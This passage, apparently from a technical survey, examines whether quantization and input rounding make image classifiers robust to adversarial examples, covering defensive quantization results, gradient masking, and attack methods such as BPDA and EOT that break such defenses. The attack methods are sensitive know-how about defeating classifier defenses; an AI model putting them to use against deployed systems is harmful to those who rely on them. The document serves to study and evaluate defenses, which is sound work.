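because each of the two values moves by at most half a step. For a layer with $n$ activations, the $L_2$ distance after rounding can therefore exceed the distance before it by up to $s\sqrt{n}$. The first blocks of the Wide ResNet have $160 \times 32 \times 32 = 163{,}840$ activations per layer. With 4 bits the step is 0.4, and the extra term is up to 162.

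No real network comes near that, since almost every activation would have to sit next to a bucket edge. But the product bound no longer guarantees anything once rounding is included. Rounding also may not remove a perturbation, even a small one. In the calculation for evenly spread activations, rounding enlarged the smallest shifts by the largest factor. So DQ works as intended only if the activations also stay away from the edges, which the penalty does not directly encourage.

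The theory also measures distance differently from the attacks. The penalty controls $L_2$ stretching, and the attacker has a budget per pixel value. Changing all 3072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ distance of

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74.$$

Cisse and colleagues acknowledge that they aim for $L_2$ robustness. To defend against perturbations with a per-pixel budget, they would have had to keep the sum of the absolute weights in each row below 1. A row of the first layer has 27 weights (3×3 pixels in three colours), and if its $L_2$ norm is 1, its absolute weights can sum to as much as $\sqrt{27} \approx 5.2$. Changing each input by 8/255 can then shift one output by as much as 0.16.

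Cisse and colleagues show that if a network has a Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ and the loss function has a constant $\lambda$, the worst loss within a budget $\epsilon$ exceeds the clean loss by at most $\lambda \Lambda \epsilon$. For the usual log-loss, $\lambda$ is at most $\sqrt{2}$. Suppose a full-precision network has a constant of exactly 1 and gives the correct class a probability of 0.99. At a distance of 1.74, the bound allows the loss to rise by as much as $1.41 \times 1.74 = 2.46$, which would lower that probability to about 0.08. So even a network with a constant of exactly 1 isn't guaranteed to classify correctly at the usual budget, unless its score for the correct class leads by a wide margin.

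The network may be much less sensitive to perturbations than these bounds suggest. The direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most, so multiplying the constants can greatly overstate how much a perturbation grows. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, gives the same caution about layer-by-layer bounds but notes that Parseval networks did become less sensitive in experiments. DQ therefore has to be tested with attacks.

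### Results under FGSM

Lin and colleagues trained the same Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with several strengths of the penalty. The table shows accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 8.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Full precision | 5 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3% | 30.2% | 19.0% | 14.1% | 8.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.0003 | 41.8% | 39.3% | 39.8% | 40.1% | 41.1% | 43.2% |
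| 0.0006 | 45.7% | 44.6% | 43.9% | 43.8% | 47.9% | 48.3% |
| 0.001 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 49.8% | 51.3% | 50.4% | 51.3% |

Most of the 1-bit network's improvement, from 9.0% to 51.3%, came from fixing its training. Without the penalty, the network classified only 42.0% of the clean images correctly, and with even the weakest penalty it reached 95.2%.

Lin and colleagues explain that the penalty helps on clean images by keeping activations inside the clamp's range, because activations outside it make training difficult. They checked this with two versions of a 4-bit ResNet, one with activations capped at 6 and the other at 1. Rescaling the neighbouring layers makes the two versions mathematically equivalent, yet with ordinary quantization they reached 94.41% and 93.49% accuracy, respectively. With DQ both reached about 95.1%. This result is useful to engineers whether or not the defense works.

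The full-precision column matters more for the robustness claim. The penalty alone raised the full-precision network from 39.3% to 49.1%. The best quantized network reached 51.8%, so the penalty accounts for 9.8 points of the gain and rounding for 2.7. The 2.7 figure overstates the benefit of rounding, because Lin and colleagues compare the full-precision network with the best of five quantized ones. At the two weaker settings, the networks with 3, 4 and 5 bits all did worse than full precision.

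They conclude that the penalty makes a network robust and that adding quantization makes it more robust still. The table is consistent with the first claim, at least for FGSM, but the evidence for the second is a difference of one to three points at a single setting of $\beta$, under a one-step attack.

### Results under PGD and transferred examples

For the harder tests, Lin and colleagues used 1-bit activations and a $\beta$ of 0.002, the value that had worked best for a 4-bit network under attack. They combined DQ with adversarial training, using either PGD or R+FGSM, which takes a random step of half the budget and then a gradient step. They chose R+FGSM over plain FGSM because their FGSM-trained network had shown signs of gradient masking. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for a budget of 8. The transferred examples come from a separately trained VGG-16.

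| Training | Clean images | FGSM | PGD | FGSM, transferred | PGD, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 39% | 1% | 63% | 64% |
| Ordinary + DQ | 95.9% | 53% | 4% | 59% | 50% |
| R+FGSM | 91.6% | 52% | 43% | 89% | 91% |
| R+FGSM + DQ | 94.0% | 63% | 50% | 91% | 92% |
| PGD | 86.6% | 46% | 44% | 83% | 83% |
| PGD + DQ | 87.5% | 53% | 50% | 86% | 86% |

Without adversarial training, DQ does not protect the network at this budget. The network kept 53% accuracy under FGSM but 4% under PGD, so its robust accuracy is at most 4%. On the SVHN house-number dataset, the corresponding accuracy under PGD was 5% without DQ and 10% with it.

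DQ looks better as an addition to adversarial training. It raised accuracy under PGD from 44% to 50% when added to PGD training and from 43% to 50% when added to R+FGSM training, and clean accuracy also rose. The largest gain was on SVHN, where adding DQ to R+FGSM training raised accuracy under attack from 30% to 47%. Clean accuracy stayed at 96.6%.

Each comparison is between a full-precision network without the penalty and a DQ network with both the penalty and 1-bit activations. Lin and colleagues report no full-precision network with the penalty in these tests, so we can't tell whether rounding contributed anything. The FGSM results suggest that the penalty accounts for most of the improvement. *On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory* (2020) also supports this. It combined adversarial training with a penalty on layers with large Lipschitz constants,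 without quantization, and found consistently higher accuracy under strong attacks than with adversarial training alone. An improvement of six or seven points from the penalty would not be surprising.

The PGD attack was also weak. Lin and colleagues used steps of length 1 and set the number of steps to

$$\left\lfloor \min(\epsilon + 4,\; 1.25\,\epsilon) \right\rfloor,$$

which gives 10 steps for a budget of 8 and only 2 for a budget of 2. A pixel value whose random starting point is −8 can get no further than +2 in 10 steps, even if the most damaging change is +8. A longer attack cost the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues about four points, and the 50% for DQ would probably fall too. Both networks in each pair faced the same attack, so the comparison is fair in that sense, but a longer attack need not lower both figures equally.

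Lin and colleagues also state that DQ consistently improves robustness to transferred examples, but their own results for CIFAR-10 with ordinary training contradict this. On transferred PGD examples, the undefended network had 64% accuracy and the DQ network had 50%. At a budget of 16, the figures were 42% and 27%. An attacker relying on a substitute network would have found the DQ version easier to fool. The claim does hold for the adversarially trained networks, and on SVHN DQ helped slightly even without adversarial training (60% against 58%).

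### Attempts to reproduce the gains

Song and colleagues, who had confirmed that ordinary quantization makes networks easier to fool, also tried to replicate DQ. They report that the results were "not as good as expected or reported". They found the method easy to implement but left it out of their comparisons because, they say, the penalty requires too much computation as networks get deeper and wider. They give no figures and do not describe their set-up, so their report is a reason for caution about DQ but does not refute it.

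In *Gradient ℓ1 Regularization for Quantization Robustness*, Alizadeh, Behboodi and colleagues (2020) re-implemented the penalty for a different purpose. They wanted networks that keep their clean accuracy when weights and activations are rounded after training, and they ran no attacks. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy before and after rounding weights and activations to 4 bits.

| Penalty during training | VGG-like, full precision | VGG-like, 4 bits | ResNet-18, full precision | ResNet-18, 4 bits |
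|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.49% | 11.47% | 93.54% | 83.98% |
| DQ penalty | 91.51% | 30.86% | 92.46% | 82.47% |
| $L_2$ norm of the gradient | 91.88% | 63.93% | 93.31% | 83.82% |
| $L_1$ norm of the gradient | 92.63% | 85.99% | 93.36% | 87.62% |

The DQ penalty helped the VGG-like network and slightly hurt the ResNet-18. On ImageNet it lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy at every precision. Alizadeh and colleagues blame the strictness of the penalty, which pushes all the singular values towards 1, including those that were harmlessly small, and whose fourth-power term makes it steep. They also repeat the objection that the singular values of a reshaped kernel can differ greatly from those of the convolution.

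Their own penalty starts from the observation that rounding error resembles an adversarial perturbation with a per-coordinate budget. If no weight moves by more than $\delta$, then to a first approximation the loss rises by at most

$$\max_{\|\Delta\|_\infty \le \delta} \langle \Delta, \nabla L \rangle = \delta\,\|\nabla L\|_1,$$

which is the calculation behind FGSM, applied to weights instead of pixels. Penalizing the $L_2$ norm of the gradient is a poor substitute, because the $L_2$ length of the rounding error grows with the square root of the number of weights. The same mismatch turned a per-pixel budget of 8 into a distance of 1.74. These results say nothing directly about attacks, but they do show that the DQ penalty is not the best way to make a network tolerate small disturbances to its own numbers.

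Nobody appears to have published an independent test of DQ under a stronger attack. *David and Goliath* (2024) comes closest, attacking quantized networks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks, but the training defenses it evaluates are defensive distillation and three forms of adversarial training, not DQ. The best evidence for DQ therefore remains Lin and colleagues' own 2019 measurements, which used attacks of at most 10 small steps at a budget of 8.

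### Later methods

Researchers have since used Lipschitz constants to decide how to quantize, rather than penalizing the constants during training. In *Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness*, Song, Ranjan and Li (2021) start with an adversarially trained network and round the weights one layer at a time. They start each layer at 1 bit and add bits until the spectral norm of the rounded weights is at most 110% of the original weights' norm and the spectral norm of the rounding error is below 0.3 (or 1.5 if the original weights' norm is 3 or more). They do this with both evenly spaced and logarithmic levels, and keep whichever gives the smaller error. They chose the thresholds by trial and don't claim a justification for them.

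On CIFAR-10, this assigned 3 bits to most of the 32 layers, 2 bits to nine layers and 4 bits to three, all with logarithmic levels. In the table, the transferred examples come from an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights.

| Weights | Clean images | PGD, white-box | FGSM (strong), white-box | PGD, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 87.3% | 46.8% | 36.8% | 80.6% |
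| 3 bits, evenly spaced | 19.8% | 17.7% | 16.1% | 16.5% |
| 3 bits, logarithmic | 33.9% | 28.5% | 21.1% | 27.1% |
| Chosen per layer | 81.8% | 48.6% | 34.7% | 75.7% |

Choosing the precision per layer recovered most of the accuracy lost to uniform rounding, at almost the same average number of bits. This is good evidence that the spectral norm of the rounding error identifies the layers that need more precision. The evidence for added robustness is weak, because the per-layer network beat full precision by 1.8 points under white-box PGD but lost 5.5 points on clean images and 4.9 under transferred PGD.

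Another line of work penalizes the size of the network's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every pixel. Near a given image, the Jacobian determines how much a small perturbation changes the output. The penalty therefore acts on the whole network, including convolutions and batch normalization, and needs no product over layers. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) applied such a penalty to full-precision networks in a second phase after ordinary training. It reports high robustness to FGSM, DeepFool and JSMA on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and further gains when combined with adversarial training.

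In a quantized network, the Jacobian describes the slope only at the training images. Because the activations are rounded, this slope has to come from a stand-in such as the straight-through estimator, which does not measure how close the activations are to a bucket edge.

Ayaz, Zakariyya and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks with Deeply Quantized Neural Networks*, took this approach to networks for very small devices. gicLAB's announcement, *Paper accepted at IJCNN 2023* (2023), lists Jacobian regularization among the paper's topics. A follow-up, *Quantitative Analysis of Deeply Quantized Tiny Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2025), uses stochastic ternary quantization and tests it on CIFAR-10 images and a set of spoken commands. On average, its network did better under white-box attacks than QUANOS, an earlier method that chooses each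 layer's precision by its sensitivity to adversarial noise. Under black-box attacks, it did better than DS-CNN, a benchmark network for tiny devices. Both comparisons are with different designs, so they can't separate the effect of the ternary values from that of the Jacobian penalty. That would require training the same architecture at full precision with the same penalty, a comparison also missing from the PGD tests of DQ.

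## The case that the robustness is only apparent

Critics of quantization as a defense argue that rounding hides adversarial examples from the usual attacks without removing them, so an attacker who searches differently will still find them. The argument began with defensive distillation, a defense that does not use low precision.

### From defensive distillation to gradient masking

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, train two networks of the same size. The first learns from ordinary labels, but its softmax divides the logits $z$ by a constant $T$, the temperature:

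$$\text{softmax}(z, T)_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The second network learns to reproduce the first one's probabilities at the same temperature, then classifies images with $T$ set back to 1. On one network, attack success fell from 95% to under 0.5%. Papernot and colleagues credited this to gradients smaller by a factor of $10^{30}$. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defense also worked against FGSM.

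The same month, Carlini and Wagner explained the effect in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016). A network that trains with its logits divided by $T$ learns to make them about $T$ times larger. With $T = 100$, the average sum of the logits' absolute values rose from 5.8 to 482. When $T$ is set back to 1, the softmax saturates as it does in the plain binary network, and most gradients round to 0.

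Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the temperature $T$ again and slightly modified an existing attack. The attack then made the defended network assign 96.4% of MNIST digits to a chosen wrong class by changing 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded on 86% and needed 45 pixels. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, they found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the size of the perturbation that a stronger attack needed.

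In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot and several of the same co-authors named the effect "gradient masking", a term for any method that leaves a model without useful gradients. They trained an ordinary substitute network on the labels that a distilled network returned. FGSM examples made on the substitute fooled the distilled network at every temperature they tried, although direct FGSM did not. The distilled network was still sensitive in much the same directions as the substitute, but an attacker could no longer find those directions from its own gradient.

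They also distinguished robustness to infinitesimal changes from robustness to finite ones. A network trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15 misclassified 10% of images under direct FGSM at 0.3, but 39% of the examples crafted on the substitute. They regarded robustness to infinitesimal changes as masking. Rounding is an extreme case, because the output of a step function stays constant under any infinitesimal change away from a bucket edge, however badly the network handles changes that cross one.

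A network can also learn to mask its gradients. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), training on one-step examples has a degenerate solution in which the network weakens the one-step attack instead of becoming robust.

### Three ways to break a gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner use the term "obfuscated gradients" only for gradient masking that results from a defense's design. They describe three types, two of which closely match forms of quantization.

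Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defense contains an operation without a useful derivative, such as hard rounding of pixels or activations, or because its arithmetic is unstable.

Stochastic gradients depend on random choices that the defense makes while classifying. The gradient from one draw is computed for a network that the next pass will not use. Examples include Galloway and colleagues' random binary weights and switching precision at random.

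The 2018 paper attributes vanishing or exploding gradients to defenses that run a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in. The result is effectively a very deep network, whose gradient is a product of many factors. Quantized networks do not normally work this way. The closest equivalent is the saturated logits of the plain binary network, which make the gradient vanish at the softmax. Because the cause is numerical, saturated logits arguably count as shattered gradients under the paper's definitions.

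Saturation can also occur in networks with no quantization or other defense. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found that ordinary networks trained on voting data often gave one class a probability of exactly 1, producing zero gradients. A modified loss function solved the problem.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients. Each is something that should not happen if the attack is working properly.

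1. One-step attacks do better than many-step attacks. A many-step attack can correct its direction along the way, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck. Rakin and colleagues' networks with learned thresholds showed this sign.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks. An attacker who knows the weights can ignore them and run any black-box attack, so the best white-box attack cannot be weaker than the best black-box one.
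3. Attacks without a budget do not reach 100% success. An adversarial example always exists at some distance, so any remaining failures are failures of the search.
4. Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. The paper suggests trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. Since the effects of random noise mostly cancel out, even a rough gradient should do better.
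5. A larger budget does not increase success. A budget of 16 permits every perturbation that a budget of 8 permits, plus many more.

These signs can appear without anyone having designed a defense. In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) studied training that protects data privacy by clipping the weight gradients and adding noise to them. Earlier researchers had reported that some settings of this method also made networks more robust. Boenisch and colleagues attacked an MNIST network trained this way, using PGD with a budget of 0.3. With strong noise and a high clipping limit, the attack's success rate stopped rising after about 10 steps and never reached 100%. A second architecture showed no such plateau. They concluded that some privacy settings mask gradients by accident. Quantization is similar, since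 any robustness it provides is a by-product of saving memory.

### What a passed check leaves open

A defense that shows none of these signs may still be useless. Carlini and colleagues call their own, longer checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" and expect that some completely ineffective defenses would satisfy all of it.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) provides an example. The table shows the accuracy of two networks on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 unless otherwise stated. SPSA estimates the gradient from the network's outputs, and AutoAttack combines several strong attacks.

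| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | PGD, no budget | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with clipped weight gradients | 93.0% | 54.0% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, PGD with a budget of 16 | 53.5% | 39.0% | 38.0% | 36.0% | 0% | 33.0% |

The first network passes the four checks that Gomes ran, which leave out the fifth, a random search. PGD lowers accuracy more than FGSM or SPSA does, the attack without a perturbation budget always succeeds, and doubling the budget lowers accuracy under PGD to 4%. Yet AutoAttack fools the network on every image. The adversarially trained network fails a check, because SPSA lowers its accuracy two points more than PGD does, but it keeps 33% accuracy under AutoAttack. A two-point gap could easily be noise, so a small violation shouldn't count for much.

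Gradient attacks should succeed more often than attacks without gradients, but researchers sometimes treat passing this check as proof that a defense's robustness is genuine. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports success rates of 31.2% to 37.2% for gradient attacks and 18.7% to 31.5% for attacks without gradients, and concludes that the robustness is genuine. But the results would look the same if the bit-depth reduction hampered both kinds of attack.

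### Backward pass differentiable approximation

Athalye and colleagues developed backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to attack networks with shattered gradients. The attacker finds the operation that breaks the gradient and chooses a smooth function that behaves similarly. The attacker runs the real network forward, rounding included, but on the backward pass uses the smooth function's derivative in place of the broken one. The attacker then takes a small step along the resulting gradient and repeats the process.

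The simplest case is a defense that rounds the pixels. If $g$ is the rounding and $f$ the classifier, then $g(x) \approx x$, so the identity function can stand in for it:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

This is the straight-through estimator applied to pixels. The attacker rounds the current image $\hat{x}$, computes the classifier's gradient at the rounded image, and uses it to update the unrounded one.

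In the earlier example of four-bit rounding, a pixel of 100 rounds to 102. If the gradient points toward a darker pixel, steps of 2 take it to 98, 96 and 94, which still round to 102. An attacker using the exact derivative would have stayed at 100. With BPDA the attacker keeps going, and the fourth step reaches 92, which rounds to 85.

The smooth approximation should be used only in the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using it in both directions made the attack many times weaker or ineffective, because the attacker then optimizes against a different network. BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack, since each step is slightly wrong. Across their attacks, Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps.

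When computing gradients, BPDA replaces the quantizer with a smooth function. For activations inside a network, a natural choice is a function with the slope that the network used in training. When activations have only two levels, any smooth function matches the jump between them poorly, and different functions give the attacker different gradients. If BPDA fails on a binary network, the attacker may have chosen a poor function.

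For vanishing gradients, the paper proposes reparameterization. The attacker sets $x = h(z)$ and searches over the new variable $z$, which avoids differentiating the repeated computation. If the logits are saturated, the attacker can simply rescale them, as with distillation.

### Expectation over transformation

Against random defenses, Athalye and colleagues use expectation over transformation (EOT), which attacks the average behavior of the network. If $t$ is a random transformation from a distribution $\mathcal{T}$, then

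$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\left[f(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\left[\nabla f(t(x))\right],$$

so the attacker can average the gradients from several draws before each step.

Galloway and colleagues' random binary weights show why this helps. For a real-valued weight $w$ between −1 and 1, the probability of +1 is $p = (w+1)/2$, so the average binary weight is

$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1 = w.$$

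With $w = 0.5$, a single draw has the wrong sign a quarter of the time, but the average over many draws approaches 0.5. For a single linear unit, averaging therefore recovers the gradient of the real-valued weights. In a deep network with binary activations, averaging gives only an approximate result, and the attacker also needs BPDA.

Stochastic activation pruning, a defense that randomly sets activations to 0, was originally tested only against a one-step attack. Averaging gradients over 10 random draws at each attack step reduced its accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031. The paper that proposed another defense, which randomly resizes and pads images, had called an attack over more random choices "computationally impossible". EOT reduced that defense's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

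### Nine defenses from one conference

Athalye and colleagues applied these techniques to the nine papers at the machine learning conference ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. The table gives the accuracy left after their attacks. The rows are not comparable because the datasets and budgets differ. Where a paper combined its defense with adversarial training, the figure is for the defense alone.

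| Defense | Type of obfuscated gradient | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations, including bit-depth reduction | Shattered | 0% |
| Detection by local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
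| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | 15% |

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They count six of these as completely circumvented and the seventh, Defense-GAN, as partially circumvented. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and the robustness claimed for them held up.

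The survey is good evidence that masking was common among published defenses. Two of the nine defenses it covers make the input discrete, but none quantizes its weights or activations. The survey is a reason to be suspicious of low-bit networks, but it can't show whether any particular one is robust.

### Limits of the objection

An attack also fails when a network really is robust. For example, when MNIST digits are rounded to one bit, most pixels cannot change within the usual budget. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* restates the objection in 2026 by pointing out that rounding has a zero derivative, but a critic also has to find adversarial examples to show that the robustness is only apparent.

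An attacker rarely has to use the quantizer's zero derivative. Networks trained with quantization already use the straight-through estimator, so an attacker can use it too, as Lin and colleagues did. The attack then depends on whether the estimator's gradient is good enough to find adversarial examples.

Quantizing to 8 bits appears neither to make a network more robust nor to mask its gradients. *AERIAL* (2026) tested networks that decode brain signals from electrical recordings. Under direct attack, the full-precision network kept 22.83% accuracy, and its 8-bit versions kept 22.57% with post-training quantization and 22.52% with quantization-aware training. Adversarial examples made on the full-precision network left the 8-bit versions at 22.78% and 22.70%. The gradients of the full-precision network and the version from quantization-aware training pointed in almost the same direction,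 with a cosine similarity of 0.998. With one or two bits the gradient estimator is much cruder, so this result may not carry over.

Gomes argues that masking is a matter of degree and proposes ways to measure it. One of the two best measures is the cosine similarity between the perturbations that FGSM and PGD produce for the same image. If FGSM's single gradient is a good guide to the worst perturbation, the two perturbations should point in similar directions. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, the similarity was 0.72 for a network adversarially trained with PGD at that budget, 0.12 for the network with clipped gradients, and 0.07 for one trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 16.

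However, an undefended ResNet-18 scored 0.06. A low score therefore can't distinguish a network that masks its gradients from one with no defense, and Gomes acknowledges that each architecture needs a robust network as a benchmark. The paper is also a rough preprint that still contains some drafting notes.

Studies of other defenses also suggest that gradient masking is a matter of degree. *Keep It Real* (2025) studied defenses that compress and rebuild an image before classifying it. One of them resisted attacks that used its own gradients but failed under BPDA and black-box attacks. Against another, PGD with the true gradients was the best attack or close to it, though BPDA sometimes did better at a budget of 16. The same network can thus mask its gradients more at one budget than at another. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that differentiable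 networks can mask their gradients too. For a low-bit network, it may be more useful to ask how many points of its reported accuracy come from masking than whether it masks at all.

### Current practice in testing defenses

Many evaluations now rely on AutoAttack. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) calls testing with it an "unwritten rule". But AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, and a defense may disrupt all of them.

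In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) used existing attack techniques to test a defense that combines predictions from noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. On 100 CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation budget of 8, accuracy was 61.8% under AutoAttack and 54.0% under PGD with 500 steps. Accuracy fell to 32.6% when they made the adversarial examples on a version without the defense's unusual rule for combining predictions, and to 27.5% when they also averaged over the randomness. More steps and a different loss function lowered it to 11.3%.

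Zhang and colleagues also ran other researchers' unit test for attacks. The tester retrains only the last layer of the defended network so that every image has an adversarial example nearby, then runs the original attack. Any failure must therefore come from a weakness in the attack. The original attack passed only 60% of the time. The test would suit quantized networks well because the low-bit layers stay in place, so the attack has to get through the same rounding.

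Evaluations of quantized networks have often been less thorough. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) notes that a recent study reporting greater robustness for 8-bit networks only applied existing attacks directly, without considering hardware-specific weaknesses. *Position* (2025) argues that poor evaluations still hold back research even on small perturbations.

Attackers make mistakes too. A co-author of the defense found a bug in the first version of Zhang and colleagues' evaluation that allowed perturbations up to ten times larger than the budget. Zhang's group now recommends saving the finished adversarial examples to disk and checking them against the original defense with a separate program.

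## Does input rounding survive an attack built for it?

Rounding pixel values gives real protection on MNIST digits, even against an attacker who knows about it, but very little on colour photographs. In 2017 and 2018, several groups used quite different attacks to show that it is weak on photographs.

### Attacks on bit-depth reduction

The crudest of these attacks computes gradients as if the rounding weren't there. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, used it against feature squeezing. They drew 100 test images, dropped those the network already misclassified, and ran a CW-style search on each for the smallest $L_2$ perturbation that causes a mistake. The search followed the gradients of a copy of the network without the rounding. After every step, He and colleagues rounded the current image and checked whether it was misclassified. They started from several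 random points and kept the successful image closest to the original. On MNIST the attack succeeded on every image at each bit depth except two bits, where it succeeded on 99%. The table gives the average size of the perturbations it needed:

| Bits per pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 (no reduction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average $L_2$ perturbation | 3.86 | 1.69 | 1.43 | 1.39 | 1.44 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.38 |

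With three or more bits, rounding made almost no difference to the attack. With one bit, the perturbation had to be nearly three times as long, at 3.86. That is enough to move about 60 fully black or white pixels to the rounding threshold of 0.5, since $60 \times 0.5^2 = 15 \approx 3.86^2$. A change of 0.5 exceeds the usual MNIST per-pixel limit of 0.3, so the attack's 100% success rate doesn't refute the argument that one-bit rounding protects most pixels within that limit.

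On CIFAR-10 with inputs rounded to three bits, the attack also succeeded on every image. Rounding increased the average perturbation from 0.214 to 0.945. Spread evenly over the image, that is an increase from about 1 to about 4.3 per value on the 0–255 scale. The larger perturbation was still hard to see.

This search has no information about where the bucket edges are, and He and colleagues acknowledge that it is not guaranteed to succeed. They also tried searching over the rounded images directly, by optimizing a probability for each level of each pixel. That worked on every MNIST image at one to seven bits, but with larger perturbations (7.49 at one bit).

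### Attacks on the detector

Xu et al. recommended feature squeezing as a detector, so an attacker must also keep the predictions for the plain and squeezed images close. He et al. added the median filter to the gradient calculation but still left out the rounding, and they kept only images with a low detection score. The attack again succeeded on every image. On MNIST, the average perturbation was 4.76, about 23% more than against one-bit rounding alone.

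On CIFAR-10 it was 0.601, less than the 0.945 for rounding alone. An image with a low score gets nearly the same prediction with and without rounding, so an attack that evades the detector will usually fool the rounded classifier too. The 0.945 therefore overstates how much three-bit rounding hinders an attacker. The altered CIFAR-10 images also had a lower average score (0.168) than the originals (0.225), so a detector that rejects high scores is unlikely to separate them.

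An attacker can evade the detector without knowing about it. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, attacked the plain network and changed only the attack's confidence setting. This setting is the margin by which the wrong class's logit must exceed all the others. Xu and colleagues had used a margin of 10, and Sharma and Chen raised it. With a larger margin, the wrong prediction is more likely to survive squeezing. If the network confidently predicts the same wrong class before and after squeezing, the detector's score is near 0.

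Sharma and Chen used 100 images from each dataset, with Xu and colleagues' networks and thresholds. Their second attack, EAD, is a version of CW that also penalizes the sum of the absolute pixel changes. The table gives the untargeted results.

| Dataset | Margin | CW, success | CW, average $L_2$ | EAD, success | EAD, average $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 1.96 | 24% | 2.29 |
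| MNIST | 20 | 15% | 2.47 | 80% | 2.77 |
| MNIST | 30 | 64% | 3.02 | 95% | 3.26 |
| MNIST | 40 | 87% | 3.59 | 97% | 3.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% | 0.27 | 46% | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% | 0.71 | 78% | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% | 1.42 | 94% | 1.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100% | 2.83 | 100% | 2.67 |

So the detector's success against CW depended largely on how soon the attack stopped. But the stronger attacks also change the image more. At a margin of 50 on CIFAR-10, the largest change CW made to any one value in an image averaged 0.13, or 33 on the 0–255 scale. Sharma and Chen judge the distortion visually minimal, but it is well above the usual limit of 8.

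### Thermometer encoding and Guo and colleagues' transformations

*Obfuscated Gradients* kept to the budgets that the defenders had chosen. To attack thermometer encoding with BPDA, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* replaces each digit on the backward pass with

$$\hat{\tau}_k(x) = \min\left(\max\left(x - k/l,\; 0\right),\; 1\right),$$

where $l$ is the number of levels and the digit is 1 if the pixel exceeds $k/l$. For a pixel of 0.66 and ten levels, the stand-in for the threshold at 0.6 is 0.06 and has a slope of 1. The stand-in for the threshold at 0.7 is 0 and has a slope of 0. The attacker now has a gradient for every threshold below the pixel's value.

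On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, the encoded network without adversarial training kept 50% accuracy under LS-PGA but 0% under BPDA. With half the budget, BPDA reduced it to 1%. For the network that combined the encoding with adversarial training, the attackers reproduced the claimed 80% under LS-PGA, then reduced it to 30% with BPDA. The transfer attack had given an upper bound of 67%, more than twice the accuracy left by BPDA.

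Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% accuracy, so adding the encoding seems to have hurt. However, Buckman and colleagues trained their network on examples from LS-PGA, and the paper attributes the result to this training because the network never learned to resist stronger attacks. The 30% therefore reflects both the weak training attack and the encoding.

Guo and colleagues' image transformations failed too. Their strongest defenses had kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet. The attack in *Obfuscated Gradients* used the identity function as the stand-in for bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, and averaged over random draws for the randomized transformations. At the smallest perturbation Guo and colleagues had considered, the attack reduced the strongest defense's accuracy to 0% and always produced the wrong class the attacker had picked.

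### A substitute trained on noisy images

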